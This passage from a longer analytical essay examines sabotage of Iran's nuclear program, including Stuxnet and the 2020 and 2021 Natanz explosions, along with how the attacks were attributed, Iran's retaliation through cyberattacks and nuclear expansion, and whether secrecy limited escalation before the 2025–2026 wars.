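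Eslami repeated on 29 November 2026 that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks. Ten days earlier, Iran, China and Russia had said inspections could resume only after a full end to hostilities and guarantees against new attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors' return.

### The price of open war

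Sabotage had milder consequences than the bombing, even if Slayton was right that Stuxnet cost its makers more than it cost Iran. Iran answered the 2025 bombing with attacks on Israel and on an American base in Qatar (Alvira, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, 2026). The consequences of the 2026 war were much wider. By early June, Iran controlled the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil and gas, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. Fuel prices were high around the world, and Iranian drones had just hit a terminal at Kuwait's main airport, killing one person and wounding dozens (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). Iranian strikes also hit data centres. In November Iran was still offering to reopen the strait in return for American concessions.

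Trump repeatedly said the purpose of the 2026 war was to prevent an Iranian bomb, so these costs belong in the comparison. The 2025 campaign seems to have achieved much more relative to its costs. It lasted 12 days and did nearly all the known damage to the enrichment plants, while the longer and costlier war in 2026 did not solve the problem of the surviving uranium.

### Did sabotage delay the bombing or help to cause it?

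Sabotage arguably gave Israel and the United States more time to become able and willing to use force, but not much. Stuxnet probably delayed Iran by three to seven months, the blackout by somewhat more than four and a half months, and the destruction of the assembly centre by one to two years for the newest centrifuge model. These delays affected different parts of the program, so they can't simply be added together, but even their sum would be less than three of the fifteen years between Stuxnet and the bombing. The 2015 deal, which took thousands of centrifuges out of use, slowed Iran more during that period.

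A short delay can still be valuable if force works better later. In 2011, when the Institute said that most people expected air strikes to be ineffectual, few would have predicted that bombs could stop enrichment for more than a year. But waiting also had a drawback for the attackers. The thousands of centrifuges that Iran added did not save its plants in 2025, but the bombs failed to eliminate the 60% uranium that it had accumulated since 2011, when it had none.

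The opposite argument is that sabotage made open force more likely by pushing Iran to move underground and enrich uranium towards 60%. Good evidence supports part of this. Iran rebuilt its assembly centre inside a mountain after the 2020 explosion and began enriching to 60% six days after the 2021 blackout. Israel and the United States later justified the bombing by saying that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, although the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. In November 2026 Eslami said that Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

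However, Iran was digging before any known sabotage of its centrifuges. The main halls at Natanz were already underground, and the other tunnels there date from 2007, two years before the breakages that analysts attribute to Stuxnet. Eslami was also talking about military attack, which Iran had reason to fear with or without sabotage.

The argument about 60% uranium is stronger, but it mainly concerns timing, since Iran built up most of the stock long after the blackout. Iran also kept expanding its program during disputes unrelated to sabotage. On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Iran announced the new plant at Isfahan and said it would replace six cascades of IR-1s at Fordow with IR-6s. Israel attacked the next morning.

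## Who carried out the attacks, and how is that known?

Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran in June 2025, but neither government has formally admitted to the earlier sabotage. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to both countries and the explosions of 2020 and 2021 to Israel. They are probably right, but the evidence is much better for some attacks than for others.

Attribution means establishing, publicly or privately, who carried out an attack. Investigators can infer from technical traces what the attackers knew and what resources they had, but attackers can plant false traces. Unnamed officials may know the truth, but readers can't tell who they are or why they are talking. Iran has a motive to blame Israel whether or not it has proof. A hint from a named official is stronger evidence because he stakes his reputation on it, and a formal admission would be the strongest.

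### What the code showed about Stuxnet's makers

Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers could have built Stuxnet in about six months, not counting testers and managers. The core development would then have taken at most five years of one person's work, which many companies or criminal gangs could afford, so the size of the team doesn't prove that a government was responsible.

The four unpatched Windows flaws are also weaker evidence than they first seemed. Analysts took the use of four at once as a sign of great resources because such flaws are valuable, but a security magazine had published details of one in April 2009, and other malware had used a second in November 2008. The two stolen certificates are stronger evidence. They belonged to Realtek and JMicron, hardware companies with offices close together, and Symantec thought somebody might have entered both buildings to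 steal them.

The best technical evidence is how much the developers knew about Natanz. Langner remarked on how detailed their information was. Criminals would have had no reason to collect such details, since the malware made no money and did physical damage only at Natanz. This points to a government that wanted to slow Iran's enrichment and had good intelligence on the plant. Several governments could fit that description, and the code doesn't identify which one.

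Langner also thought that control of the operation had shifted between the two versions, from a small group of control-system specialists to a larger organisation with its "center of gravity in Maryland", where the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) has its headquarters. He thought so because the later version relied on Windows exploits and stolen certificates, which are the specialty of a large hacking agency. This is an informed guess based on the style of the attack.

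The clues that got the most press attention are the least reliable. The developers left the word "myrtus" in a file path. Myrtus is the myrtle plant, and Hadassah, the Hebrew for myrtle, was the original name of Queen Esther, who saved the Jews of Persia in the Bible. But the word could also stand for "my RTUs", since a remote terminal unit (RTU) is a type of industrial controller. The malware also marked infected computers with the number 19790509, which looks like a date. Iran executed a prominent Jewish businessman on 9 May 1979, but the number could refer to one of the many other events of that day.

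*The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus* (Schneier, 2010) described how a rumour of Israeli involvement spread from the computer press to the mainstream press without its caveats. Once people believed the theory, they easily found more evidence for it. Symantec warned readers not to infer who was responsible from "myrtus", because attackers would naturally want to implicate someone else.

Shared code can also link one operation to another. According to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, Iran said in November 2011 that it had contained Duqu, malware that reused some of Stuxnet's code. The overlap suggests that the same developers made both, but it doesn't identify them.

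### The leaks of 2012

On 1 June 2012 the New York Times published Sanger's account of the operation, which named the United States and Israel. His sources, unnamed "participants in the program", said that the operation began in 2006 under President George W. Bush with the code name Olympic Games, and that the NSA and a secret Israeli unit wrote the malware together. D'Ascanio (2015), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reprints long extracts from the account as a case study for law students.

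The participants also described how the Americans tested the malware. Libya had given up its nuclear weapons program in 2003 and handed over centrifuges it had bought from the Khan network, which also supplied Iran's design. The United States stored them at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee. Officials borrowed some, spread the tests over several national laboratories so that few staff would understand the purpose, and used the malware to destroy the machines. If this account is true, it explains how the developers could know what their commands would do to an IR-1.

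Later evidence supported one part of the account. In June 2012, the oldest publicly known sample of Stuxnet dated from June 2009, but Sanger's sources said the first attacks had disrupted centrifuges in 2008. Symantec disclosed the 2007 version the following year, so the sources had described an earlier phase of the campaign before outside analysts identified it.

Other details in the article don't fit the evidence. It says that a new version of the malware brought down almost 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, soon after the world discovered Stuxnet. According to the inspectors' counts, the mass loss happened around the end of 2009, and the number of machines receiving gas rose by about 1,000 between August and November 2010. The sources also said that the malware escaped from Natanz through a programming error, which Langner showed to be impossible. One official blamed the Israelis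 for the error, so the American sources may have had a reason to prefer that account. The attackers had also set up Stuxnet's control servers in November 2005, before the date the sources gave for the program's start.

These errors suggest that the sources knew more about who ran the operation than about its technical history, which is plausible for people who sat in White House meetings. That month the Washington Post also reported that officials called the attack the work of American and Israeli experts (*Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts*, Small Wars Journal, 2012). The second report adds some support, but readers cannot tell whether the two newspapers relied on the same people.

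Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, came closest to speaking openly. He told the New York Times that Stuxnet was the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction and that "Somebody crossed the Rubicon", but he didn't say who. According to the same article, the United States had never admitted using cyberweapons. The United States and Israel were very likely jointly responsible for Stuxnet, but only unnamed officials have described how the two countries divided the work.

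### The Dutch engineer

In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, had brought Stuxnet into Natanz. Van Sabben did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). The AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, had recruited him in 2005. He has since died, so he cannot confirm or deny the story.

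Van Sabben's reported role fits the early version of Stuxnet, which somebody had to deliver, but it cannot explain the infections of 2009 and 2010. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) dates his act to 2007, and NL Times' *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge* dates it to 2008. The attackers did not compile the self-spreading version until June 2009, so his part would have been in the pressure attack.

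The infiltrator's reported identity has already changed once. When de Volkskrant revealed a few years earlier that the Dutch services had recruited him, he was believed to be an Iranian engineer. It is also unclear how he delivered the malware and whether he knew what he was carrying. OODA Loop's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* reports that he allegedly installed it on a water pump. Since the known versions of Stuxnet spread through Windows computers, the pump would have had to come with an infected laptop, USB stick or project file.

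According to Cyber Daily, neither van Sabben nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation. Dutch News reports that the cabinet and the parliamentary committee that oversees the secret services were not told at all, and that several members of parliament demanded an investigation. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the Dutch services are unlikely to have acted independently. The reporting is detailed and based on a two-year investigation, but it is not official confirmation.

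### The explosion of July 2020

Within a day of the explosion at the centrifuge assembly centre, a previously unknown group calling itself the Homeland Cheetahs claimed responsibility in a video and messages. It said its members were disgruntled former Iranian soldiers and security staff. AP's *Risks grow after blast hits Iran's nuclear program* noted that the claim only increased suspicion of foreign involvement. A group of insiders might have existed and worked with a foreign service, but the claim alone is poor evidence of either.

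An accident was a reasonable theory for the first few days. Around the same time, there were explosions near an Iranian missile complex and at a power plant, and a gas leak at a petrochemical plant. Satellite images of Natanz made an accident less likely because they pointed to a single large detonation. Some people suspected a cyberattack because of Stuxnet, but The Strategist's *What caused the explosion at a nuclear facility in central Iran?* (2020) judged a bomb the simpler and more plausible explanation.

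Three days after the explosion, Fassihi and colleagues reported in the New York Times that a Middle Eastern intelligence officer and a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had both said a bomb caused it. Their agreement matters because they came from different sides, although neither was named. The Strategist wrote that by 10 July both the New York Times and the Washington Post had cited intelligence officials who attributed the attack to Israel.

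Israel neither confirmed nor denied attacking Natanz. According to the Arms Control Association, its foreign minister, Gabi Ashkenazi, responded to a question about the explosion by saying that "our actions in Iran [are] better left unsaid". He thus acknowledged that Israel had acted in Iran, but not that it had attacked Natanz.

Iran said on 3 July that it knew the cause of the explosion but would not publish it for "security reasons". A week later, a foreign ministry spokesman said it was too early to confirm the cause publicly, but that any foreign agents involved would face severe consequences. The Strategist dates Iran's accusation against Israel to 7 July, which seems to be a misreading. On that day Nour News, an outlet with ties to Iran's Supreme National Security Council, published a commentary that called the explosion "a deliberate attack", but the government was still refusing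 to name a culprit three days later.

Someone very likely bombed the assembly centre. Israel probably did it, given the target and the intelligence officials' statements, but no public physical evidence links the bomb to Israel.

### The blackout of April 2021

The next attack was attributed much faster. On 11 April 2021, the day of the blackout, Salehi called it "nuclear terrorism" and several Israeli news outlets reported that Israel had carried out a cyberattack. By the next day, intelligence officials had confirmed an Israeli role to the New York Times, according to ASIS International's *Disruption at Iranian Atomic Site Called ‘Nuclear Terrorism’* (2021). They said a large explosion had caused the blackout, which made a purely digital attack less likely. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, blamed Israel and promised revenge. The White House said the United States was "not involved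 in any manner", which left open whether Israel was.

On 17 April Iranian state television named a suspect, Reza Karimi, a 43-year-old from the city of Kashan. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, it didn't explain how he could have entered one of the country's most secure sites. The Iranian report showed what looked like an Interpol wanted notice, but The Times of Israel's *Iran said to ask Interpol to arrest Natanz ‘sabotage’ suspect* reported that Karimi was not on Interpol's public list and that the organisation would not say whether Iran had asked for help.

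Iranian accounts of the suspect's escape also conflict. State television said he had left the country before the explosion, according to Oman Observer's *Iran asks Interpol to arrest ‘sabotage’ suspect* (2021). Nuclear Engineering International, which spells his name Kadimi, reported that Iran's ambassador in Vienna said the suspect had worked at the plant and fled after Iranian intelligence identified him. Iran may well have found the right man, but it published no evidence that outsiders could check.

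Two months later, Yossi Cohen, who had just been replaced as head of Mossad, gave the most revealing account on the Israeli Channel 12 program *Uvda*. The interviewer, Ilana Dayan, asked where he would take her if they could visit Natanz. He said he would take her to the cellar, where "the centrifuges used to spin", and added that it no longer looked as it had.

Euronews' *Mossad's ex-chief hints Israel attacked Iran's nuclear assets* (2021) called Cohen's interview the closest Israel had come to acknowledging the attack. Israeli journalists must submit security stories to military censors, so the state had apparently allowed the interview to air. Cohen never claimed the attack, but an interview with a named former chief who had direct knowledge, apparently approved by the censors, is better evidence than any of the anonymous leaks.

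The sources disagree more about the method than about the attacker. Dayan said in a voiceover that the man responsible had supplied marble foundations, already packed with explosives, for Iran's centrifuges. She spoke of "these explosions", which could mean the blackout, the explosion of 2020 or both. Alireza Zakani, the Iranian member of parliament who said thousands of centrifuges had been lost, claimed 300 pounds of explosives had entered Natanz inside equipment returned from repair abroad. Neither account comes with documents. The early Israeli reports of a cyberattack were probably wrong.

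The public evidence that Israel carried out the attack on the Karaj workshop later in June is weaker. It consists mainly of the similarity of the target and the timing, soon after Cohen's interview.

### How long attribution took

The table gives the time from each attack to three later events. For Stuxnet, the count starts on 23 June 2009, when the self-spreading version infected its first known computer. The table dates the first suspicion to 16 September 2010, when Langner and his team published their finding that the malware targeted Iran's nuclear program.

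| Attack | First public suspicion | Unnamed officials name the attacker in the press | Iran's government blames a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009 | 15 months | 35 months | 17 months, but only "Westerners" |
| Assembly centre, July 2020 | 1 day | 3 to 8 days | Not in the first 8 days, but before June 2021 |
| Blackout, April 2021 | Same day | Within 1 day | About 1 day |

Most of the difference comes from the method of attack. Stuxnet's developers designed it to make the damage look like ordinary breakage, and it stayed hidden for almost a year. After its discovery in June 2010, officials still took almost two years to name the attackers in the press. Nobody could hide an explosion that commercial satellites could photograph, or a blackout that stopped the whole underground plant.

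By 2020, journalists and analysts also had a suspect in mind, since they already blamed Israel for Stuxnet and for killing Iranian scientists. That made attribution faster without improving the evidence. With only three cases, the steady fall in the delays could also be partly chance.

### Why Iran sometimes said nothing

According to AP's analysis of the 2020 explosion, one reason Iran avoided a direct accusation was that it would have raised the pressure on the country's leaders to respond, which they apparently did not want to do yet. The Strategist suggested that the attack might even have been intended to provoke a reaction that would justify air strikes, in which case Iran's silence denied the attackers that reaction.

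A victim that publishes its findings also gives its attackers useful information. The attackers cannot easily inspect the damage, so they could learn from an honest account how well their plan worked, and from details of the investigation which of their agents or methods were still safe. Iran's claim in 2010 that it had stopped the virus before it did harm, and its initial statement in 2021 that the blackout had damaged nothing, are consistent with a wish to withhold this information. Embarrassment could also explain them, since each attack showed that saboteurs had reached a heavily guarded site.

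Attackers killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012 and another, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. According to The Iran Primer, Iran usually blamed Israel and sometimes the United States. It arrested ten Iranians over the first killing and executed one of them in 2012. A government cannot pass off a shooting or a car bomb as a technical fault, as it might with sabotaged centrifuges, so it gains little from staying quiet.

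In late November 2010, President Ahmadinejad blamed the United States and Israel for bombing two scientists, one of whom died. But when he admitted the damage to the centrifuges, he said only that "they" had succeeded in creating problems.

Iran's quick accusation of Israel in April 2021 is harder to explain by fear of escalation, since Zarif promised revenge. But negotiations on reviving the nuclear deal had just begun, and blaming Israel let Iran present itself as the injured party while staying in the talks. Zarif said Iran would not "fall into their trap" and would not let the sabotage affect the negotiations. The accusation also helped Iran justify its response, enriching uranium to 60%.

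### Why an attacker might want suspicion without proof

Secrecy protects a saboteur's methods, but an attack that nobody discovers cannot frighten anyone. Langner pointed out that the pressure attack would have been useless as a display of power if analysts had never found it. An attacker who wants to discourage future work needs the victim to know, or at least believe, who was responsible.

Cohen made a similar point about Mossad's theft of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018. Prime Minister Netanyahu announced the theft three months later, and Cohen defended the announcement as a message to Iran's leaders that "you have been infiltrated". In the same interview he said Israel sometimes offered Iranian scientists a way out if they changed careers. A scientist is more likely to accept such an offer if he thinks Israel can reach him.

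Netanyahu could admit to the theft because it destroyed nothing and he wanted to use the documents in public. Admitting to sabotage would be riskier. In a case study, D'Ascanio asks students whether Stuxnet violated the UN Charter, and whether anyone can apply the laws of war without first establishing which state was responsible. A government that admits nothing can avoid answering such questions. It also spares its allies from having to approve or condemn the attack, and leaves the victim room not to retaliate.

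Even so, the leaks were not necessarily part of a plan. Officials talk to reporters for their own reasons, and one government's hints can harm another. After the 2021 blackout, Israel's Channel 12 reported that the Biden administration had rebuked Israel for endangering the American position in the talks with Iran by "chatting and bragging". The censors' apparent approval of Cohen's interview is good evidence of deliberate signalling in that case. There is no similar evidence for Stuxnet, and American officials did not name the two countries until two years after the malware was exposed, by which time it could no longer work in secret.

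A suspected attacker can also be blamed for things it didn't do. In the summer of 2020 people speculated that Israel was behind explosions at a missile site, a medical facility and a factory as well as at Natanz, though The Strategist found no evidence of foul play in the other incidents. Such speculation may help an attacker who wants Iranian managers to see sabotage behind every failure, but it is a risk for one who wants to limit retaliation, because Iran could strike back over an accident.

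## How did Iran retaliate?

Iran responded to the covert attacks by launching cyberattacks, attempting violence a few times, and expanding its nuclear program while restricting inspections. It relied mainly on cyberattacks in 2012 and on the nuclear measures in 2020 and 2021. It never used open military force in response to sabotage at a nuclear site.

The table pairs each response with the attack that most plausibly prompted it. Some of these links are much better supported than others.

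| Attack on Iran | Iran's apparent response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010 | Attacks on American bank websites, from about December 2011 and almost weekly from September 2012 | 18 to 27 months |
| Last of four killings of scientists, January 2012 | Failed attempts to kill Israeli officials, February 2012 | 1 month |
| Data-wiping malware in the oil industry, April 2012 | Data-wiping malware at Saudi Aramco, August 2012 | 4 months |
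| Explosion at the assembly centre, July 2020 | Construction of an underground replacement, announced in September 2020 | 2 months |
| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | Law expanding enrichment and restricting inspections, December 2020 | Days |
| Blackout at Natanz, April 2021 | Announcement of 1,000 more centrifuges and 60% uranium | 2 days |

### The cyberattacks of 2012

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company and the largest in the world, and replaced their files with an image of a burning American flag. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Leon Panetta (2012), then the American defense secretary, said that Aramco had to replace more than 30,000 computers and called the attack probably the most destructive on a private company up to then. CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited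 cyber defence centre, says the malware erased data on three quarters of Aramco's office PCs. Oil production continued because it ran on separate networks. Two weeks later, a similar attack hit RasGas, a gas company in Qatar.

The attacks on American banks did less lasting harm. They were distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of hijacked computers send a website so much traffic that customers can't reach it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians For Conducting Coordinated Campaign*, they began in about December 2011 and became almost weekly between September 2012 and May 2013. They hit 46 companies on more than 176 days, with up to 140 gigabits of traffic a second. Hundreds of thousands of customers lost access to their online accounts, and the banks spent tens of millions of dollars on their defences,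 but the attackers stole no customer data. According to Anderson and Sadjadpour's *Iran's Cyber Threat* (2018), the banks had improved their defences so much by July 2013 that another wave had little visible effect.

Previously unknown groups claimed both campaigns and gave motives unrelated to centrifuges. The Cutting Sword of Justice said it had attacked Aramco over Saudi Arabia's conduct in Syria, Bahrain and other countries. The group behind the bank attacks demanded that YouTube remove an anti-Islamic video, *Innocence of Muslims*, according to Tom's Guide. The video can't have prompted the first bank attacks, which began before it appeared online in 2012.

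American officials blamed Iran for the attacks on both Aramco and the banks. The evidence is better for the banks, because prosecutors named seven men in 2016 and said they worked for two companies sponsored by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. No court has tested these allegations. Officials gave the press no specific evidence that Iran attacked Aramco.

### Was this an answer to Stuxnet?

The best evidence on Iran's motives is an April 2013 NSA memo leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) quotes its finding that intercepted communications showed the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector". Senior Iranian officials knew of the attacks, though the quoted passage doesn't establish that they ordered them.

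"Western activities" covers more than Stuxnet, which was probably one of several grievances. By September 2012, four Iranian scientists had also been killed, and the New York Times had named the United States and Israel as Stuxnet's makers that June. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) reports that Iranian officials also found new evidence in 2012 that the United States was preparing surveillance or cyberattacks on their networks.

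The link between Stuxnet and the attack on Aramco is weaker. In April 2012, malware had wiped hard drives at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company, reportedly in an Israeli operation. NSA analysts compared the Aramco attack with this earlier one and thought Iran had learned from it. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets the memo as linking both Iranian campaigns to both Stuxnet and the oil attack, but the quoted passages about Aramco mention only the attack on Iran's oil industry.

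Iran also had a commercial motive. Jeffrey Carr, a security analyst quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Shamoon likely the malware used against Saudi oil giant Aramco*, suggested that Iran wanted to discourage Aramco from pumping more oil to replace the Iranian exports that sanctions had blocked. This motive is compatible with retaliation for the oil attack, which would fit the similar method and the four-month gap. The Washington Institute, a think tank, noted that an insider may have helped the attackers, which could explain why they targeted a Saudi company in response to something the United States had done.

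Iran took at least a year and a half after Stuxnet's discovery to retaliate, perhaps because its abilities were limited. The NSA had seen no destructive cyberattack from Iran before the one on Aramco. Anderson and Sadjadpour trace Iran's hacking groups largely to the protests of 2009, when the government used them against its own citizens. Each group had no more than ten people, used simple methods, and was still far from capable of an operation like Stuxnet. For the bank attacks, the groups hijacked thousands of websites that ran outdated software.

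Iran's cyberattacks therefore only loosely matched the sabotage of its centrifuges, since they wiped office computers and blocked websites rather than breaking industrial machines. One of the seven men also allegedly gained access to the controls of a small dam in New York State in 2013, but its gate was disconnected for maintenance. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran saw cyberattacks as a tool for "asymmetric but proportional retaliation", according to a monograph by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, FDD (2018). The Washington Institute suggested that Iran might have deliberately imposed only brief costs on American banks to avoid reprisals, while causing heavy damage in Saudi Arabia, which was less able to hit back.

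Anderson and Sadjadpour found that disruptive attacks between Iran and the United States decreased as relations improved after the 2015 nuclear deal, but Iran continued to attack Saudi Arabia. In late 2016 a new version of Shamoon destroyed data at Saudi government offices and companies.

### Attempts at violence

Iran may also have tried to kill Israelis in response to the killing of its scientists. Anderson and Sadjadpour list failed attempts on Israeli officials in Georgia, India and Thailand, which they describe as apparent retaliation. All three took place in February 2012, within about a month of the fourth scientist's death. The timing and targets make Iranian retaliation plausible, though Iran could deny involvement, as it could with the attacks on Aramco.

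After the April 2021 blackout, Iran's foreign ministry vowed revenge on Israel. Within three days, Israeli media reported an attack on an Israeli-operated ship off the United Arab Emirates, opposite the Iranian coast, according to Ynetnews' *Timeline of Iran-Israel tensions since Natanz incident*. But Iran and Israel had blamed each other for attacks on ships since March, so this one might have happened without the blackout. The reports contain no physical evidence of who was responsible, so the case for retaliation at sea rests on timing and Iran's threat, and is much weaker than the case for the bank attacks.

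Iran's response to the 2020 explosion at the assembly centre was even more restrained. In the first days it did not publicly threaten any country by name, and no known reprisal followed. Iran responded with open military force only after the bombing of 2025 and 2026. In the second war, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it turned to "horizontal escalation", attacking energy plants, airports and other economic targets in countries across the region.

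### Retaliation through the nuclear program

The rise in Iran's uranium output during the Stuxnet attacks is poor evidence of retaliation. Output rose from 80 to 120 kg a month, and the Cato Institute and others suggest that the attacks spurred Iran on. But Iran was already expanding its enrichment plant, and it did not know at the time that anyone was attacking it. When it began enriching to 20% in February 2010, four months before Stuxnet's discovery, it said it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

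The connection between the attacks and Iran's response is much clearer from late 2020. On 27 November, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Within days, parliament passed a law ordering the atomic energy organisation to enrich uranium to 20% and to install 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges within a year. The law also ordered the government to end the extra inspections that Iran had accepted under the 2015 deal, unless other countries eased sanctions on its oil and banks within two months. Iran started enriching to 20% in January 2021 and restricted the inspectors in February.

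The killing helps to explain the timing of the law, but sanctions explain much of its content. The law was officially titled a plan to lift sanctions, and lifting them would have ended the restrictions on inspectors. President Rouhani opposed it because he thought it would harm diplomacy, but Fakhrizadeh's death strengthened members of parliament who already wanted a harder line.

Iran responded faster to the blackout. On 12 April 2021, a day after the explosion, Foreign Minister Javad Zarif wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Iran would replace the damaged machines with "even more advanced and sophisticated" ones, according to The Iran Primer. The next day Abbas Araghchi, Iran's chief negotiator, announced that Iran would add 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz and enrich uranium to 60%. Enrichment to 60% began on 17 April.

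Araghchi said Iran was enriching uranium to 60% to make medical isotopes, while Rouhani called the move a direct response to the attack, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Rouhani's explanation fits the timing better, because before the blackout Iran had been enriching to 20% for three months and had not announced any plan to go to 60%.

The promise of 1,000 new centrifuges was less significant, since Iran formally notified the IAEA of only 696. Araghchi also mentioned only 60 damaged centrifuges, but about 3,000 were out of use six weeks later. Iran had reasons to understate the damage and exaggerate its response.

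Iran also responded by restricting inspectors. Eleven days after the explosion at the assembly centre, Andrea Stricker wrote in FDD's *Iran Could Face a Summer of Nuclear Sabotage* (2020) that she expected Iran to rebuild underground and reduce its cooperation with the IAEA. Iran did both, and it removed the agency's cameras from Karaj after the attack there.

### Why this was the cheapest answer

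Enriching uranium to 60% took Iran little effort. In November 2021 it was producing 42 kg a year. Each kilogram takes about 17 separative work units (SWU) if the feed is already enriched to 5% and the waste is left at 2%, so a year's output required a little over 700 SWU, or about 6% of Iran's capacity at the time. Iran already had the feed material and the centrifuges, and it could start within days.

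The decision also did Iran little diplomatic harm at first. It killed nobody and was not a military attack that would oblige Israel or the United States to respond. European governments expressed "grave concern", and the White House called the decision provocative but said it remained committed to the talks. Zarif presented the decision as something Iran could trade, writing that Iran would stop all its "remedial measures" once the United States had lifted its sanctions and Iran had verified this. A missile fired at Israel would have given Iran nothing to trade and might have started a war.

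Parts of this response were reversible. Iran could have diluted the uranium or sent it abroad, as it had done with most of its enriched uranium under the 2015 deal, and put the new centrifuges in storage. But its engineers would have kept what they had learned from running advanced cascades at high enrichment levels. The IAEA also cannot reconstruct the missing record of centrifuge production. A later agreement could limit the number of centrifuges Iran declared, but inspectors would be less sure that none were hidden.

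Reversing course also became politically harder for Iran as the stock grew. In 2021 it could have given up a few kilograms of 60% uranium without losing much, but by 2025 the stock was its most valuable asset in negotiations. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how being close to a bomb may deter enemies, who fear that pressure will push the country into building one, but may also invite them to attack before that happens. Israel gave Iran's closeness to a weapon as its reason for bombing the country in June 2025.

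### Did secrecy keep the conflict small?

Supporters of covert action often claim that it limits escalation, because a victim who cannot prove who attacked it can hold back without losing face. The political scientist Austin Carson developed the most careful version of this argument. *Secret wars* (Carson, 2018) examined foreign interventions in four wars, from Spain in the 1930s to Afghanistan, and argued that governments intervene secretly to keep wars limited.

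Secrecy can limit a war by keeping the public and hardline politicians from demanding a stronger response, and by signaling to the enemy that the intervening government wants to keep the fighting within bounds. An enemy who shares that wish may help to keep the secret. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American ones, and Washington knew but kept quiet. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) cites American intelligence reports of as many as 30,000 Russians taking part and more than 150 aircraft flying daily missions. Carson's most relevant point for Iran is that silence can be useful even when the secret is widely known, because a government that hasn't formally accused anyone is under less pressure to retaliate.

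Iran's behaviour in April 2021 partly fits this theory. Zarif blamed Israel in public, but in his formal letter to the UN he wrote that Iran was "refraining from any final judgement as to the culprit" until it had finished investigating. The Vienna talks had begun a week earlier, and some members of parliament wanted to end them. Without a verdict, Zarif had a reason to continue them. The talks went on, and Araghchi said the attack had strengthened Iran's resolve to make progress in them.

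The United States showed similar restraint in 2012. In his speech that October, Panetta described the attacks on the banks and Aramco at length without naming Iran as the attacker. He also warned potential aggressors that the United States could trace them. Iran, too, benefited from having front groups claim its attacks.

Carson's theory may not apply to sabotage in peacetime, because he studied outside powers that joined other countries' wars. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), John Schuessler objected that the major powers could tolerate losing these wars, which may be why they fought in secret. The stakes of Iran's nuclear program were far higher for both Iran and Israel. Dan Reiter argued in the same roundtable that the choice between secret and open action also depends on what the mission requires, since a large operation cannot stay hidden. Israel could secretly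 break a few thousand centrifuges but not disable all 22,000. On this view, the sabotage stayed limited because its aims were limited, and it was secret as a result.

Lindsay offers another explanation, arguing that cyberattacks are most attractive to a government when deterrence already gives both sides good reasons to avoid open war. If so, Iran held back after Stuxnet mainly because it feared what the United States and Israel could do to it, and would have held back even if it had known exactly who was responsible.

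Commentary from the time suggests that Iran had its own reasons for restraint. In July 2020, Stricker thought Iran might avoid a violent response because one could destroy what remained of the nuclear deal and bring back UN sanctions. She expected that restraint to weaken if the deal collapsed. Givens, Sanders and Douglas point to Iran's weak conventional forces and diplomatic isolation. They argue that Iran may prefer cyberattacks because it can obscure their origin and avoid a cycle of reprisals that might endanger the regime. Deniability in this case protects the weaker side when it retaliates, and does not require the victim to ignore the first attack.

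Iran's weakness and its interest in a deal seem to have restrained it more than doubt about who was responsible. Within days of the blackout, anonymous officials revealed Israel's role in leaks that *Natanz and Anonymous Israeli ‘Chatter’* (Blum, 2021) discussed at the time, and that June Yossi Cohen came close to admitting the attack. If deniability had been the main reason for Iran's restraint, Iran should have become more aggressive as Israel's role became clearer, but it still did not attack Israel openly.

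But weakness does not fully explain Iran's responses either. In June 2025 Iran was arguably weaker than in 2021, because Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, Iran's ally, and some of Iran's air defences. Iran was also in talks with Washington. Yet it fired missiles back when Israel bombed it. Suzanne Maloney, an Iran specialist speaking on a Lawfare podcast, called the bombing the first direct Israeli assault on the nuclear program "in a public attributable way". It is much harder for a government to wait for an investigation when it is attacked openly.

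The comparison is imperfect because the bombing also killed senior commanders and did far more damage than any sabotage. An earlier case suggests that Iran's response may depend more on the target and the seriousness of the loss than on whether the attacker admits responsibility. In April 2024 an air strike on Iran's consulate compound in Damascus killed several Revolutionary Guards officers, including two generals. Israel did not formally claim the strike, but Iran retaliated openly by launching more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel.

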